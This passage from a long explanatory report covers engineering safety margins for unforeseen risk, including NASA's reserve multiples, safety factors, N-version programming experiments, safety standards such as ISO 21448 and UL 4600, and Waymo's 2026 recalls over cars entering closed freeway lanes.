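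NASA programmes routinely keep reserves for cost, schedule and weight, and past cost overruns help explain why. Adjusted for inflation, Apollo cost about three times its early estimate, the James Webb Space Telescope 3.6 times and the Shuttle 4.6 times. But NASA did not require a similar reserve for the probability of losing a crew, so engineers could compare the calculated risk directly with the permitted limit. Benjamin and colleagues propose a safety margin based on the historical record.

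| Unforeseen risk as a multiple of calculated risk | Kind of system | Main evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | At least 125 flights or equivalent uses, and the risk has levelled off | Four launch systems after 125 flights |
| About 1 | Familiar technology, little time pressure, safety before cost | Delta |
| About 2 | New technology and significant time pressure, but safety still comes first | Shuttle, if the post-Columbia improvements had been in place from the start |
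| About 4 | The same pressures, with cost or schedule at least as important as safety | Shuttle, first 75 flights |
| Up to 9 | Extreme time pressure, schedule well ahead of safety, technology far beyond experience | Molniya and Soyuz |

(They recommend a multiple of 1 even for a rocket like Delta, although they found almost no unforeseen risk in its record.)

Management also affects the multiple. Benjamin and colleagues expect more unforeseen risk where information flows only down a hierarchy, or where several suppliers share responsibility without enough oversight. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because one organisation supplied data in imperial units to another whose software used metric. Time pressure seems especially important. One method for estimating human error assumes that a constant shortage of time makes errors five times as likely.

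To see how the margin works, suppose the highest acceptable risk for a new crewed spacecraft is 1 loss in 200 flights, and the engineers calculate 1 in 400. Without a margin, the spacecraft passes easily. If its unforeseen risk is four times the calculated risk, the total is

1/400 + 4 × 1/400 = 1/80

and it fails. To pass, the calculated risk c has to satisfy

c + 4c ≤ 1/200

so it can be at most 1 in 1,000. Dezfuli and colleagues describe the same rule as subtracting the margin, here 4 in 1,000, from the threshold. They also allow developers to reduce the margin by dealing with the sources of unforeseen risk. If the managers relax the schedule and put safety before cost, a multiple of 2 may be appropriate, and a calculated risk of 1 in 600 is enough. This gives managers a reason to improve how they run the programme, though it also gives them a reason to describe it too favourably.

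The rule assumes that unforeseen risk falls in proportion to calculated risk. Benjamin and colleagues defend this by pointing out that repairs often protect against more than the accident that prompted them. After Columbia, NASA began inspecting the Shuttle in orbit for foam damage, and the inspections also helped find damage from tiny meteoroids. They concede that a narrow repair doesn't do this. Suppose the engineers in the example reduce the calculated risk from 1 in 400 to 1 in 1,000 by fixing a single valve. The unforeseen risk is still 4/400, or 1 in 100, so the total is about 1 in 91. The spacecraft meets the rule, but its risk is more than twice the acceptable level.

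### Safety factors and probabilistic design

Engineers kept reserves long before they calculated probabilities of failure. A safety factor is the ratio of the load a structure can bear to the load it is expected to bear. A bridge with a safety factor of 2 should hold twice the greatest load its designers expect. The earliest use of the term in the Oxford English Dictionary dates from 1858. A safety margin, in the strict sense, is an added amount, such as the minimum distance between two aircraft, rather than a multiple.

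*Safe Design* (Hansson, 2006) lists five things that safety factors are meant to cover: heavier loads than expected, weaker materials than expected, an imperfect theory of how the structure fails, unknown ways of failing, and human error. Engineers can often describe the first two with probabilities, though test data are a poor guide to extreme cases. The other three concern mistakes in the theory or its use. Hansson doubts that a calculation can correct for the possibility that it is wrong.

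Hansson gives the example of a shipbuilder with a convincing plan for an unsinkable ship. Analysts calculate that lifeboats would cost more than $1 billion for each life saved, so the money would save far more people elsewhere. Hansson thinks a good engineer should still install the lifeboats, because the analysts could be wrong. Ord and colleagues propose allowing for the chance that an argument is flawed, which supports his conclusion. In their example, this allowance raised the estimated risk about a thousandfold. A similar correction here would reduce the cost to around $1 million per life.

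Toxicologists use safety factors in much the same way. *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules* (Clausen and Cantwell, 2007) describes how toxicologists start with the highest dose that had no observed harmful effect on animals. They commonly divide it by 10 because humans may be more sensitive than the animals, and by another 10 because some people are more sensitive than others. If that dose is 50 milligrams per kilogram in mice, the limit for humans is 0.5 milligrams per kilogram. These factors of 10 are conventions based on experience, and toxicologists can apply them without knowing the probability of harm at each dose.

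Probabilistic methods have been replacing safety factors in many fields. *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?* (Doorn and Hansson, 2011) argues that engineers need both. Probabilistic risk assessment helps them set priorities and compare the effects of safety measures, but in most applications it can't provide an objective probability of failure. Safety factors remain indispensable for dangers to which nobody can assign a meaningful probability.

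Supporters of probabilistic design can reply that a safety factor conveys little about how safe a structure is. In *AI-assisted reliability-based design framework for tunnel concrete linings in weak rocks* (2026), a lining with a safety factor of 1.11, which should be just strong enough, had an estimated failure probability above 38%. *Reliability based structural design* holds that a Bayesian analysis should in principle cover all uncertainties, but notes that engineers in practice still add other safety concepts.

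Many engineers already combine the two approaches. According to the *Safety Factors IEC 61400 1 ed 4 background document*, written for the international wind turbine standard, committees used to set safety factors by judgment and now often calibrate them with probabilistic methods. This makes the factors more consistent. But a committee that reduces a factor until it covers only the uncertainties included in the calculation removes the reserve for errors in the calculation itself, which was Hansson's reason for using a safety factor.

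### Costs and missing records

Reserves also have drawbacks. To save fuel, aircraft designers typically use safety factors of only 1.3 to 1.5, as *The science underlying frugal innovations should not be frugal* notes, and such low values require very rigorous design. Massie and Morris observe that some space programmes can't accept the extra weight or cost of large margins. Their engineers then protect against known hazards and learn about the others when they occur.

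Developers can meet a margin on calculated risk through better management or more testing, without adding weight. But the margin may delay the first flight or rule out a useful design. Benjamin and colleagues do not calculate whether the benefit outweighs these drawbacks, which depends on the consequences of an accident and the alternatives available.

The multiples are also hard to transfer to a technology without a comparable history. Benjamin and colleagues admit in the earlier version of their study that nobody can evaluate the unforeseen part precisely, and they say in the final version that most of the data come from spaceflight. They offer the table as a guide to the typical size of the multiples, for use when the calculated risk comes from a complete assessment and agrees with experience of similar systems. The choice of multiple depends on which historical record seems relevant,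 as does the choice of correction factor when scientists borrow one to widen their error bars.

If the engineers of a driverless car have never listed the ways its neural network could fail, they have no calculated risk to multiply, even if working under time pressure with new technology seems to place their company near the bottom of the table. It would also be unclear when the margin could shrink, even after a long period of operation. A rocket needs 125 flights of the same or an equivalent design, and a retrained neural network may not count as equivalent.

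## How are systems designed to withstand failures nobody foresaw?

Developers cannot use a multiple of the calculated risk if they have not calculated the risk. Some safety measures need neither a calculation nor a complete list of hazards, because they limit the harm whatever the cause. For example, a ship's lifeboats help after a collision, a fire or a hull failure. The *Titanic* had sixteen watertight compartments, four of which could flood without danger. According to Hansson, people therefore believed the ship was unsinkable, and it carried lifeboats for only about half of those on board.

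Even lifeboats require some foresight, because their designer has to know that ships can sink, but not why a particular ship will. Similarly, the engineers of a driverless car know that it could hit someone, and they can prepare for that without knowing what would cause it.

### Four principles of safe design

*Principles of engineering safety* (Möller and Hansson, 2008) collects 24 principles from the safety literature and sorts them into four categories: inherently safe design, safety reserves, safe failure and procedural safeguards. Machine-learning researchers have since proposed a rough equivalent for each category.

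Inherently safe design removes a hazard instead of controlling it. A builder who uses fireproof materials does not have to keep temperatures low. The proposed equivalent in machine learning is an interpretable model that relies on causes instead of coincidences. If developers could see that their pedestrian detector was relying on the painted stripes of crosswalks, they could correct it before using it on other streets. The comparison is loose because an interpretable model only makes a flaw visible, and somebody still has to notice it.

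Safety reserves include the numerical margins and safety factors that engineers add to a design. In machine learning, developers can create a reserve by not training for average accuracy alone. Suppose 100 of the detector's 10,000 test images show wheelchair users, and it misses 10 of them but only 40 of the other 9,900 pedestrians. Its average miss rate is 0.5%, but near a hospital where 20% of pedestrians use wheelchairs, it would miss 2.3% of pedestrians. A second detector that misses 2% of wheelchair users and 0.6% of everyone else does slightly worse on the original test, but would miss only 0.9% near the hospital. This reserve would protect people even if the developers had never thought of the hospital, as long as they had thought of wheelchair users.

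A system designed for safe failure enters a harmless state when something goes wrong. A dead man's handle stops a train when the driver lets go, whether the driver has fallen asleep or had a heart attack. The equivalent for an AI model is abstention, which means withholding its answer in difficult or unusual cases and passing them to a person or a simpler system.

Procedural safeguards govern what people do, and include operator training, maintenance and incident reporting. For machine learning, the proposed equivalents are user interfaces that help people avoid mistakes and open data that outsiders can check. Human review is another safeguard, but the Uber crash showed that it works only if the reviewer has enough time and attention.

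### Preventing, removing, tolerating and forecasting uncertainty

Gansch and Adee classify safety measures by how they handle uncertainty. Engineers can prevent it by keeping a design simple or restricting where the system operates. They can remove it by analysing the design during development and observing the system in use. They can also make the system tolerate it, for instance with overlapping sensors or networks that report their own uncertainty. Finally, they can forecast how much uncertainty remains to help decide whether to release the product.

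Gansch and Adee put prevention first because it makes further measures unnecessary. For unknown unknowns, they trust removal during use more than built-in tolerance, because tolerance depends on what the designers already know. In their example, a camera recognises only cars and pedestrians, and 10% of the objects it encounters are something else. They assume that it misses 70% of these unknown objects, reporting nothing, compared with 4.5% of cars and pedestrians. Unknown objects would then make up more than 60% of the objects it misses. A second camera with the same two categories would help little, but engineers who studied recordings from the road could add a third category.

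This judgment is compatible with the case for lifeboats because the two concern different kinds of tolerance. Unlike a backup camera, a lifeboat does not have to recognise the problem. Driving slowly doesn't depend on recognising the problem either, because a car at 30 kilometres per hour has only 36% of the kinetic energy it has at 50, whatever it hits. Gansch and Adee also accept that prevention and removal will not be enough, so cars still need some built-in tolerance.

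Engineers can learn about a hazard from use only after somebody has encountered it. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend recording less serious problems as early warnings. If a car is supposed to stay at least a metre from pedestrians, frequent violations reveal a problem before anyone is hurt. But the car's own log will not record a violation if the car did not detect the pedestrian, so engineers also need another sensor or reports from people.

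### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Redundancy means having more than one component for the same job. It works well for hardware that wears out, because two pumps rarely wear out at the same moment. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* points out that this does not mean redundancy works as well for design faults in software. Two copies of a program contain the same faults. In N-version programming, several teams therefore write their own programs from one specification, and the system uses the majority answer. The system's reliability depends heavily on how often the programs fail on the same input.

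*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reported a large test of whether such failures are independent. Knight and Leveson asked 27 students at two American universities, 3,000 miles apart, to each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were not allowed to discuss the task with each other. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the testing would not remove the same faults from every program.

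Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared their results with those of another program that had already been through several million tests. The students' programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed in just under 1% of cases. If pᵢ is the failure rate of program i and the failures are independent, the chance that two or more programs fail on the same case is

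1 − P₀ − P₀ × Σ pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ), where P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₂₇)

P₀ is the chance that none of the programs fails, and the last term is the chance that exactly one does. With the observed failure rates, the formula gives about 126 shared failures in a million cases. The actual number was 1,255, roughly ten times as many and about 100 standard deviations higher. At least three programs failed in 704 of these cases, and eight failed in two of them.

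Some of the programs contained the same mistakes. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. This mistake caused one program to fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. About half of all the faults appeared in two or more programs. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, made several of the same mistakes as others.

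Programs can also fail together without containing the same mistake, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and every program fails on a random 10% of those and on none of the easy ones. Each program then fails on 0.1% of all inputs. Under independence, two programs would fail together once in a million inputs, but they actually do so with probability

0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001

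or once in 10,000. The programmers in this example do not influence each other at all. Their programs fail together a hundred times as often as expected simply because they all find the same inputs hard.

### The criticisms and the reply

The experiment drew strong criticism from Algirdas Avizienis, a computer scientist at UCLA who had developed N-version programming, and from some of his former students. They argued that the problem was too small, the testing inadequate and the development process too casual. They also said that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults, and that their own experiments had given different results.

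*A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* answered that none of the UCLA experiments had tested statistically whether failures were independent. The critics had counted identical faults, but a voting system fails whenever most of its programs fail together, even if their faults differ. The programs in the two UCLA experiments with published failure rates were much less reliable than Knight and Leveson's, although one of those experiments may have used unusually difficult test cases. The largest UCLA study had a 64-page specification that prescribed many of the algorithms, so its programs had less room to differ.

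The strongest evidence in the reply is an experiment led by NASA, in which teams at four universities wrote 20 programs using a method closely related to the one the critics recommended. One of the critics took part in the analysis, and the results again contradicted the assumption that the programs fail independently. The critics' point about scale is harder to answer. The students' programs had at most about 1,000 lines, and both experiments used small programs written at universities, so they cannot show how large the effect would be in industry. Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the problem they had studied.

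### What diversity still buys

Shared failures reduce the benefit of diversity but don't eliminate it. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, a single program failed about 700 times in a million cases on average, and a group of three failed about 40 times. If the programs had failed independently, the group would have failed about once. In NASA's experiment, the rate fell from about 6,000 to 200 per million. These 17-fold and 30-fold improvements are substantial, but developers might have achieved as much by spending the money on testing one program more thoroughly. Knight and Leveson knew of only one of these university experiments that had compared the two approaches.

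Testing cannot show how rare shared failures are when a system must be very highly reliable. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli find the other arguments that failures are independent too weak to rely on.

Diversity is more useful when a system has a safe state, because engineers can then treat disagreement as a warning. Swedish State Railways used two programs to control signals in the Gothenburg area and turned the signals red if the results differed, without having to determine which program was right. The system would still miss a mistake that both programs made.

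Until recently, the cost of writing several programs limited the method mostly to safety-critical systems. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that language models have made extra versions much cheaper, and that people have begun experimenting with them again. But language models also share some of their errors, so ten generated programs may provide much less protection than ten programs that fail independently.

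Knight and Leveson recommend looking for shared causes of failure instead of relying on chance to make designs different. A driverless car's radar and camera use different physical signals, so darkness affects them differently. But some situations may be difficult for every sensor and every network. In San Francisco, a Cruise robotaxi ran over and dragged a pedestrian whom a human-driven car had just knocked into its path. Bloomfield and Rushby question whether any test set would have included such a case.

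### Knowing when to stop

Suppose the pedestrian detector reports low confidence on 200 of the 10,000 test images, and these include 40 of its 50 misses. If the car slows down whenever confidence is low, it slows down for all but 10 of the misses, but it also slows down unnecessarily 160 times. A lower confidence threshold would reduce the unnecessary slowdowns, but the car would also fail to slow down for more of the misses.

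In the remaining 10 misses, the network was confidently wrong. A language model that abstained whenever its repeated answers differed in meaning would have the same weakness, because it would still make many of the consistent errors that Tan and colleagues studied in 2025.

The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes a similar weakness in novelty detectors, which warn when an object differs from those in the training data. A network learns mainly the features it needs for its training task. If a new object differs only in some other feature, the network represents it the same way as a familiar one, and the detector raises no alarm. Developers can test the detector by leaving some kinds of object out of the training data. But they cannot check before release whether the omitted objects are representative of those the system will encounter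 later.

A system that abstains also needs something safe to do next. A train can stop, but a car that stops abruptly on a freeway creates a new danger. The National Academies recommend combining caution with a search for more information. If a car cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead, it should slow down as it approaches so that its cameras get a better view. At night it could also turn up its headlights. If the object is unfamiliar and seems able to move, the car should leave plenty of room.

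Developers can avoid some difficult situations by restricting the operational design domain, the conditions in which a system is allowed to operate. For example, they might let a car drive itself only on freeways, in daylight and in good weather. This reduces the number of hazards they have to foresee, but the car has to detect when it is leaving the domain. Satellite positioning can show that it is on a freeway, but detecting fog may require a learned vision system, which can also be wrong. A physical restriction is more dependable. A shuttle bus on its own fenced track does not need a complex vision system to avoid other traffic.

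Neither kind of restriction excludes everything unexpected. A mattress can fall off a truck on a sunny freeway, and a child can climb a fence. The National Academies call such environments open worlds, because new kinds of objects and events appear even within the permitted conditions.

### A simple guard for a complex system

In a run-time check, a separate component, often called a guard, monitors the main system while it operates and intervenes if it is about to break a safety rule. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of an unmanned aircraft that is safe as long as it stays within a certain block of airspace. A conventional navigation system checks its position, and a conventional guidance system takes over if it is about to leave. Engineers can verify both systems without understanding the neural network that normally flies the aircraft. The guard works whether the network has misread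 an image, received a bad update or failed in a way nobody imagined.

A car is harder to guard because its safety depends on where other people are. Suppose it gets into 100 dangerous situations per million miles, 60 because it plans badly and 40 because it overlooks something. A guard that checks the car's plans against the main system's picture of the road can prevent at most the first 60. If a pedestrian is missing from that picture, a plan to drive through her position will pass the check. Bloomfield and Rushby criticize several proposed guards for driverless cars for this reason.

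Engineers can give the guard its own sensors and simple conventional software, as in some automatic emergency brakes. Such a guard can brake without classifying the obstacle, but it brakes abruptly and may react to harmless objects. It also covers only some kinds of accident. In tests by the American Automobile Association, current emergency brakes were somewhat effective against rear-end collisions but did not help against sideways collisions at intersections. A guard with learned perception could recognise more dangers and react earlier, but engineers could not verify it in the same way. In their 2025 revision, Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that methods for making learned perception trustworthy are not yet an adequate basis for such a guard.

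### Several layers

Because each of these measures can fail, engineers often combine them in layers, an approach called defence in depth. Sweden's planned store for nuclear waste puts the waste in copper canisters, surrounds them with clay and places them deep in rock. If the copper fails for a reason nobody included in the calculations, the clay and rock may still contain the radioactive material. Hansson notes that ordinary risk calculations would not require all these barriers, so the reason to have them all is that the calculations may be wrong.

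Nuclear power stations usually have a control system for normal operation, a second system that keeps the plant within safe limits, and a third that shuts it down. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest a similar arrangement for cars, with a main system, a more cautious learned system and a simple emergency brake. Suppose the main system makes a dangerous mistake every 1,000 miles and the cautious system corrects 90% of them. The emergency brake then has to act every 10,000 miles. If the brake fails once in every 1,000 of these cases, the car has an uncorrected mistake every 10 million miles.

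This calculation assumes that the brake is as reliable in these cases as in others. If heavy rain causes most of the mistakes and also makes the brake fail once in 50 cases, the distance falls to 500,000 miles. Physical components can also fail from a shared cause. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because one type of vibration affected all three parts of a redundant system.

Layers can also conflict. A self-driving car's main system might correctly classify an object as a cardboard box and plan to drive over it, while the emergency brake detects only an obstacle and stops the car. Engineers therefore have to design the layers together. But the more information and assumptions the layers share, the more likely they are to fail for the same reason.

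### Protecting the pedestrian detector

Engineers could combine these measures in the driverless car as follows.

| Measure | Uncertainty it mainly addresses | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Combine several camera frames | Aleatory: random noise in one frame | A pedestrian hidden in every frame |
| Slow down when an ensemble of networks disagrees | Epistemic: too few similar training images | A mistake that all the networks make |
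| Compare the camera's positions with those from a separately calibrated radar | Systematic: a misaligned camera | An error in the reference point used to align both |
| Brake for anything in the car's path, without predicting where pedestrians cross | Structural: a wrong assumption about crosswalks | A person who steps out too late for the car to stop |
| Study near misses and update the software | Structural errors and unknown unknowns that have appeared in use | The first serious accident of a new kind |
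| Drive more slowly | All of them, by reducing the harm | Injuries that occur even at low speed |

Driving more slowly protects against the most causes of accidents, but it makes every trip longer. At a steady 30 kilometres per hour, a 10-kilometre journey takes 20 minutes, compared with 12 minutes at 50. Engineers can calculate this delay exactly but can calculate only part of the benefit, because it includes protection against accidents they have not thought of.

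## How do safety standards decide that the unknown part is small enough?

Engineers could always add another layer of protection or slow the car further, so somebody has to decide when the residual risk, the risk that remains after all safety measures, is low enough. Safety standards set out how companies should make and justify that decision. They can set a numerical limit for the part of the risk that engineers can calculate. For the rest, they mostly prescribe how to do the work and what to document.

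### Numbers for hardware, procedures for design

IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission, is the general standard for electronic safety systems, and several industries have adapted it. It would apply, for example, to a controller that constantly adjusts a valve to keep tank pressure below 8 bar. The standard separates random hardware failures, which happen at unpredictable times as parts degrade, from systematic failures. A systematic failure comes from a flaw in the specification or design and recurs whenever the same conditions do.

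Developers give the controller a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4, depending on how much risk it has to remove. For equipment in continuous use, each level limits the rate of dangerous hardware failures. By the rule of three, testing a single copy to show with 95% confidence that it meets these limits would take a very long time.

| Level | Limit on dangerous failures | Running time needed without a failure |
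| --- | --- | --- |
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100,000 hours | 34 years |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1 million hours | 340 years |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10 million hours | 3,400 years |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100 million hours | 34,000 years |

For hardware, engineers calculate the rate of dangerous failures from the failure rates of the parts. If the controller has 20 critical parts and each fails dangerously once in a billion hours, the controller fails dangerously once in 50 million hours, which satisfies SIL 3. Manufacturers can supply the rates for the parts because they have sold huge numbers of identical ones and counted the failures.

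A design mistake has no such record. Suppose the programmers forgot that the pressure sensor reads zero for a minute after a power cut. Every copy of the controller then ignores the pressure during that minute. The failure rate depends on how often the power goes out, which engineers could look up. But they would do so only if they knew about the mistake, and then they would correct it.

IEC 61508 therefore lists techniques for avoiding design mistakes, graded by safety integrity level (SIL), rather than setting a separate failure rate for them. In the 2010 edition, tests that take every branch in the program are "recommended" at SIL 1 and 2 and "highly recommended" at SIL 3 and 4. Formal methods, which include mathematical proofs about a program, are highly recommended only at SIL 4. The standard also advises against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 and above.

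The usual objection is that a good process is weak evidence of a good product. Nobody has established the hourly failure rate that results from a given set of techniques, so following a SIL 3 process doesn't show that software meets the failure limit SIL 3 sets for hardware. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, programs written to the same specification varied widely in reliability even though they had all passed the same kind of acceptance test. Industrial processes are far stricter than that student exercise and probably narrow the range, but finding out by how much would require records of finished products, which companies seldom publish.

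Process evidence is more convincing when it counts against the software than when it counts in its favour. If a team never reviewed its specification, an assessor has good reason to distrust the software. Still, a strict process rules out some kinds of mistake.

### When nothing is broken

ISO 26262, the car industry's version of IEC 61508, assumes that a system is safe as long as it does what its designers intended. The Uber car that killed Elaine Herzberg was unsafe even when it worked as intended, because its software had no provision for jaywalkers. In 2022, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO 21448, on "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), to cover such cases.

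According to a draft of the standard, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2021), these hazards come from gaps in the specification or limits in performance. These gaps and limits cause harm only when combined with a triggering condition, such as an uncommon road sign that the specification left out. The draft notes that the gaps could also count as systematic faults, but they need different remedies because a developer can follow a specification perfectly and still build a dangerous car.

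ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios into four areas.

| | Known | Unknown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Not hazardous | Area 1 | Area 4 |
| Hazardous | Area 2 | Area 3 |

Suppose the pedestrian detector often misses people under large umbrellas, and nobody has noticed. This scenario belongs to Area 3. When a tester discovers it, it moves to Area 2. The developers then train the detector on umbrellas or keep the car off the road in rain, and test whether the measure works. If it does, the scenario moves to Area 1. Development should shrink both hazardous areas, but developers can list only the scenarios in Area 2.

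The standard's clause on Area 3 asks developers to evaluate the residual risk from unknown scenarios and judge whether it is acceptable. They need an acceptance criterion, which ISO allows to be qualitative or quantitative. The draft suggests using traffic statistics to set a limit on accidents per kilometre, and comparing an unwanted steering correction with a gust of wind, since drivers can cope with gusts.

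Driving 3 million kilometres on randomly chosen trips without an accident would be evidence that a car meets a limit of one accident per million kilometres. This test would cover known and unknown scenarios together, so nobody would have to list the unknown ones. But the result would have the usual limits of road testing.

### Running out of new hazards

Companies may also argue from the rate of discovery. If testers found 20 new hazards in the first months and none recently, few seem to remain. Two imaginary cars show why this reasoning fails when many rare hazards remain. Car A has 20 hazards, each of which appears once in 100,000 miles. Car B has the same 20 and another 200 that each appear once in 100 million miles.

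In a million miles of testing, the developers of both cars will almost certainly find and fix the 20 common hazards. Car B's developers will also find and fix about two of the rare ones. Both teams then drive another 200,000 miles. Car A has no hazards left to find, and Car B has a 67% chance of showing none, although 198 remain. In a fleet that drives 4 million miles a week, those 198 hazards together would appear about eight times a week.

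If 200,000 miles of testing reveal no new hazards, the upper bound on how often new ones appear is about one per 67,000 miles. This bound is useful, but we can infer little from it about how many different hazards exist. It also assumes that the search continued as before. A simulator that varies the same 50 traffic situations will eventually stop producing surprises because it has exhausted its own variations, even though real roads vary in more ways.

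### Standards for autonomous and learned systems

UL 4600, first published in 2020 by the American standards organisation UL, is written for autonomous products. It requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The standard does not set a pass mark for road testing. It contains long lists of topics and common pitfalls that the safety case has to address, so a company can learn about hazards that other people have already identified.

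UL 4600 also calls for safety performance indicators, measurements with a threshold that test a claim in the safety case. Suppose a company claims that its cars enter a closed freeway lane less than once in 10 million freeway miles. If they do so twice in the first million miles, the claim is almost certainly wrong, because even cars at the claimed limit would have only a 0.5% chance of two or more entries in that distance (if entries are independent). An indicator can also reveal a cause that nobody imagined, if that cause leads to an effect the company is measuring.

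ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI in road vehicles. It covers the training data as well as the finished model, and calls for an argument that the AI component meets its safety requirements. In 2025 ISO added a broader specification, ISO/TS 5083, for the safety of automated driving systems. Developers can use these documents to check whether their data cover rain, darkness and wheelchair users, but they can check only for conditions that someone has thought to list.

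### Recording doubts

Many assessors want a safety case to include the reasons why it might be wrong, which safety engineers call defeaters. Suppose the developers claim that the pedestrian detector is safe in the city at night, citing its miss rate of 0.5%. A reviewer objects that all the test images show dry streets. The developers can test on wet streets, restrict the car to dry nights, or leave the doubt open and explain why they consider it tolerable. Whichever they choose, the safety case records the objection and the answer, so a later reader can reopen the question.

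Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University have proposed reporting how many of the recorded doubts the developers have resolved, such as eight out of ten. This helps a reader find the two open ones, but it is a poor measure of safety, because a team that thought of only the eight easy doubts would score eight out of eight.

Bloomfield and Rushby address doubts that nobody has raised by asking assessors to judge that the argument is "indefeasible", meaning that no credible new information would overturn the decision. Assessors cannot measure this directly, but they can give people who did not build the system time to attack the argument, and they can compare the argument with past accidents.

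Reviewers could also estimate how many doubts they have missed by using a method that ecologists use to count fish. Suppose one reviewer finds 10 doubts, another independently finds 8, and 4 appear on both lists. The second reviewer found 40% of the first one's doubts, so the 8 doubts on the second list are probably about 40% of the total, which would be 20. Together the reviewers found 14, so about six would remain. But some doubts are easier to think of than others, so the two lists usually overlap too much and the estimate comes out too low. The estimate also leaves out doubts that neither reviewer could have thought of.

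A safety case can also become a formality. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The Royal Air Force had a safety case for the Nimrod, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found it full of errors. Many of the people involved had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. The fire probably started when fuel reached a hot pipe, a danger that a careful analysis should have caught.

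### Waymo's cars in closed freeway lanes

Waymo's difficulties with freeway construction in 2026 show how a hazard can move through these categories. According to *Self-Driving Cars on U.S. Freeways*, the company's cars carried employees and other guests on freeways for more than a year before paying customers could ride on them. Waymo also tested the cars over millions of miles on public roads, on closed courses and in simulation.

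On April 11, 2026, a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into a planned freeway construction zone, and there were five more such entries on April 19. Waymo's Field Safety Committee restricted freeway driving until the company introduced measures to improve how its cars handled closures. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into lanes with active construction, and the committee restricted freeway driving again. These dates come from *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed in June with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator.

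The notice covered 3,871 vehicles and gave two possible causes: the cars had failed to recognise the construction zone, had been "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", or both. The July version of NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes the software remedy, which recognised construction zones better, gave them more weight relative to other hazards and slowed the car when it might be inside one. Waymo also changed how it tracked planned closures and gave its remote staff more ability to help. Freeway driving resumed on June 25.

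The problem returned in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents involving closed lanes between October 1 and November 6. Waymo updated its software on November 6 to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes, according to *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026), but Rivers reports three more incidents on November 9.

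The sources disagree on the date of the Route 101 incident. In Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026), a state spokesperson dates an entry by three cars on Route 101 to November 5. If this is the same incident as the one dated November 9, and the earlier date is correct, it happened before the update and doesn't show that the update failed. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, published on November 17, places the Route 101 incident in the previous week, which fits November 9 better.

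On November 11, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, citing "recurring incursions" into active construction zones. The DMV also cited a car that appeared to try to get past a traffic break, in which highway patrol officers hold back the traffic behind them. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo then stopped freeway driving in all its markets, although the order applied only in California.

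Waymo filed two more recalls on November 19, each apparently covering its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One concerned closed freeway lanes, for which Waymo was still working on a remedy and reported no collisions or injuries, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). The other concerned intersections where police direct traffic by hand. It followed a collision that happened after something briefly blocked a car's view of an officer.

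### A known hazard that came back

Construction zones were already a known hazard on freeways, and cones and signs exist to keep cars out of them. But before April, Waymo may not have known the triggering condition, a car prioritizing other hazards over a row of cones. In the terms of ISO 21448, that combination could have been in Area 3 (unknown hazardous scenarios) while construction zones in general were already in Area 2 (known hazardous scenarios). As with the Good-Turing estimate, whether a scenario counts as unknown depends on how finely one divides the types.

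By the end of May, the combination was known too. Waymo had recorded 13 entries and restricted freeway driving twice, and its decision to resume in June implied that it considered the remaining risk acceptable. The autumn incidents are therefore better described as the result of a known hazard that the company underrated, like the Shuttle's O-rings and foam. Some may have had new triggers, but after two clusters of incidents in the spring, Waymo could have foreseen that possibility.

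NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes an earlier recall that fits the same pattern. Waymo reported in May that on faster roads its cars might slow down but not stop after detecting a flooded lane that could be impassable. The developers had evidently thought of floods, since the software could detect them, but the car's response was inadequate.

Outsiders will find it difficult to tell how badly Waymo misjudged the risk. The June notice gives the number of entries but not the freeway miles driven or the closures passed correctly, so nobody can calculate a rate from it. The entries are also far from independent. All 13 in the spring happened on three days, because cars with the same software tend to make the same mistake at similar closures. A summer with few or no entries could therefore mean that the remedy worked, or only that the cars met few difficult closures.

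For a hazard in Area 2, which covers known hazardous scenarios, developers following ISO 21448 verify the system's response to those scenarios and judge the remaining risk. The unknown part of this case was how many variations the tests would have to include. For example, Waymo's measures for planned closures would not have helped with a police traffic break, which is unscheduled.

### Learning from cars in service

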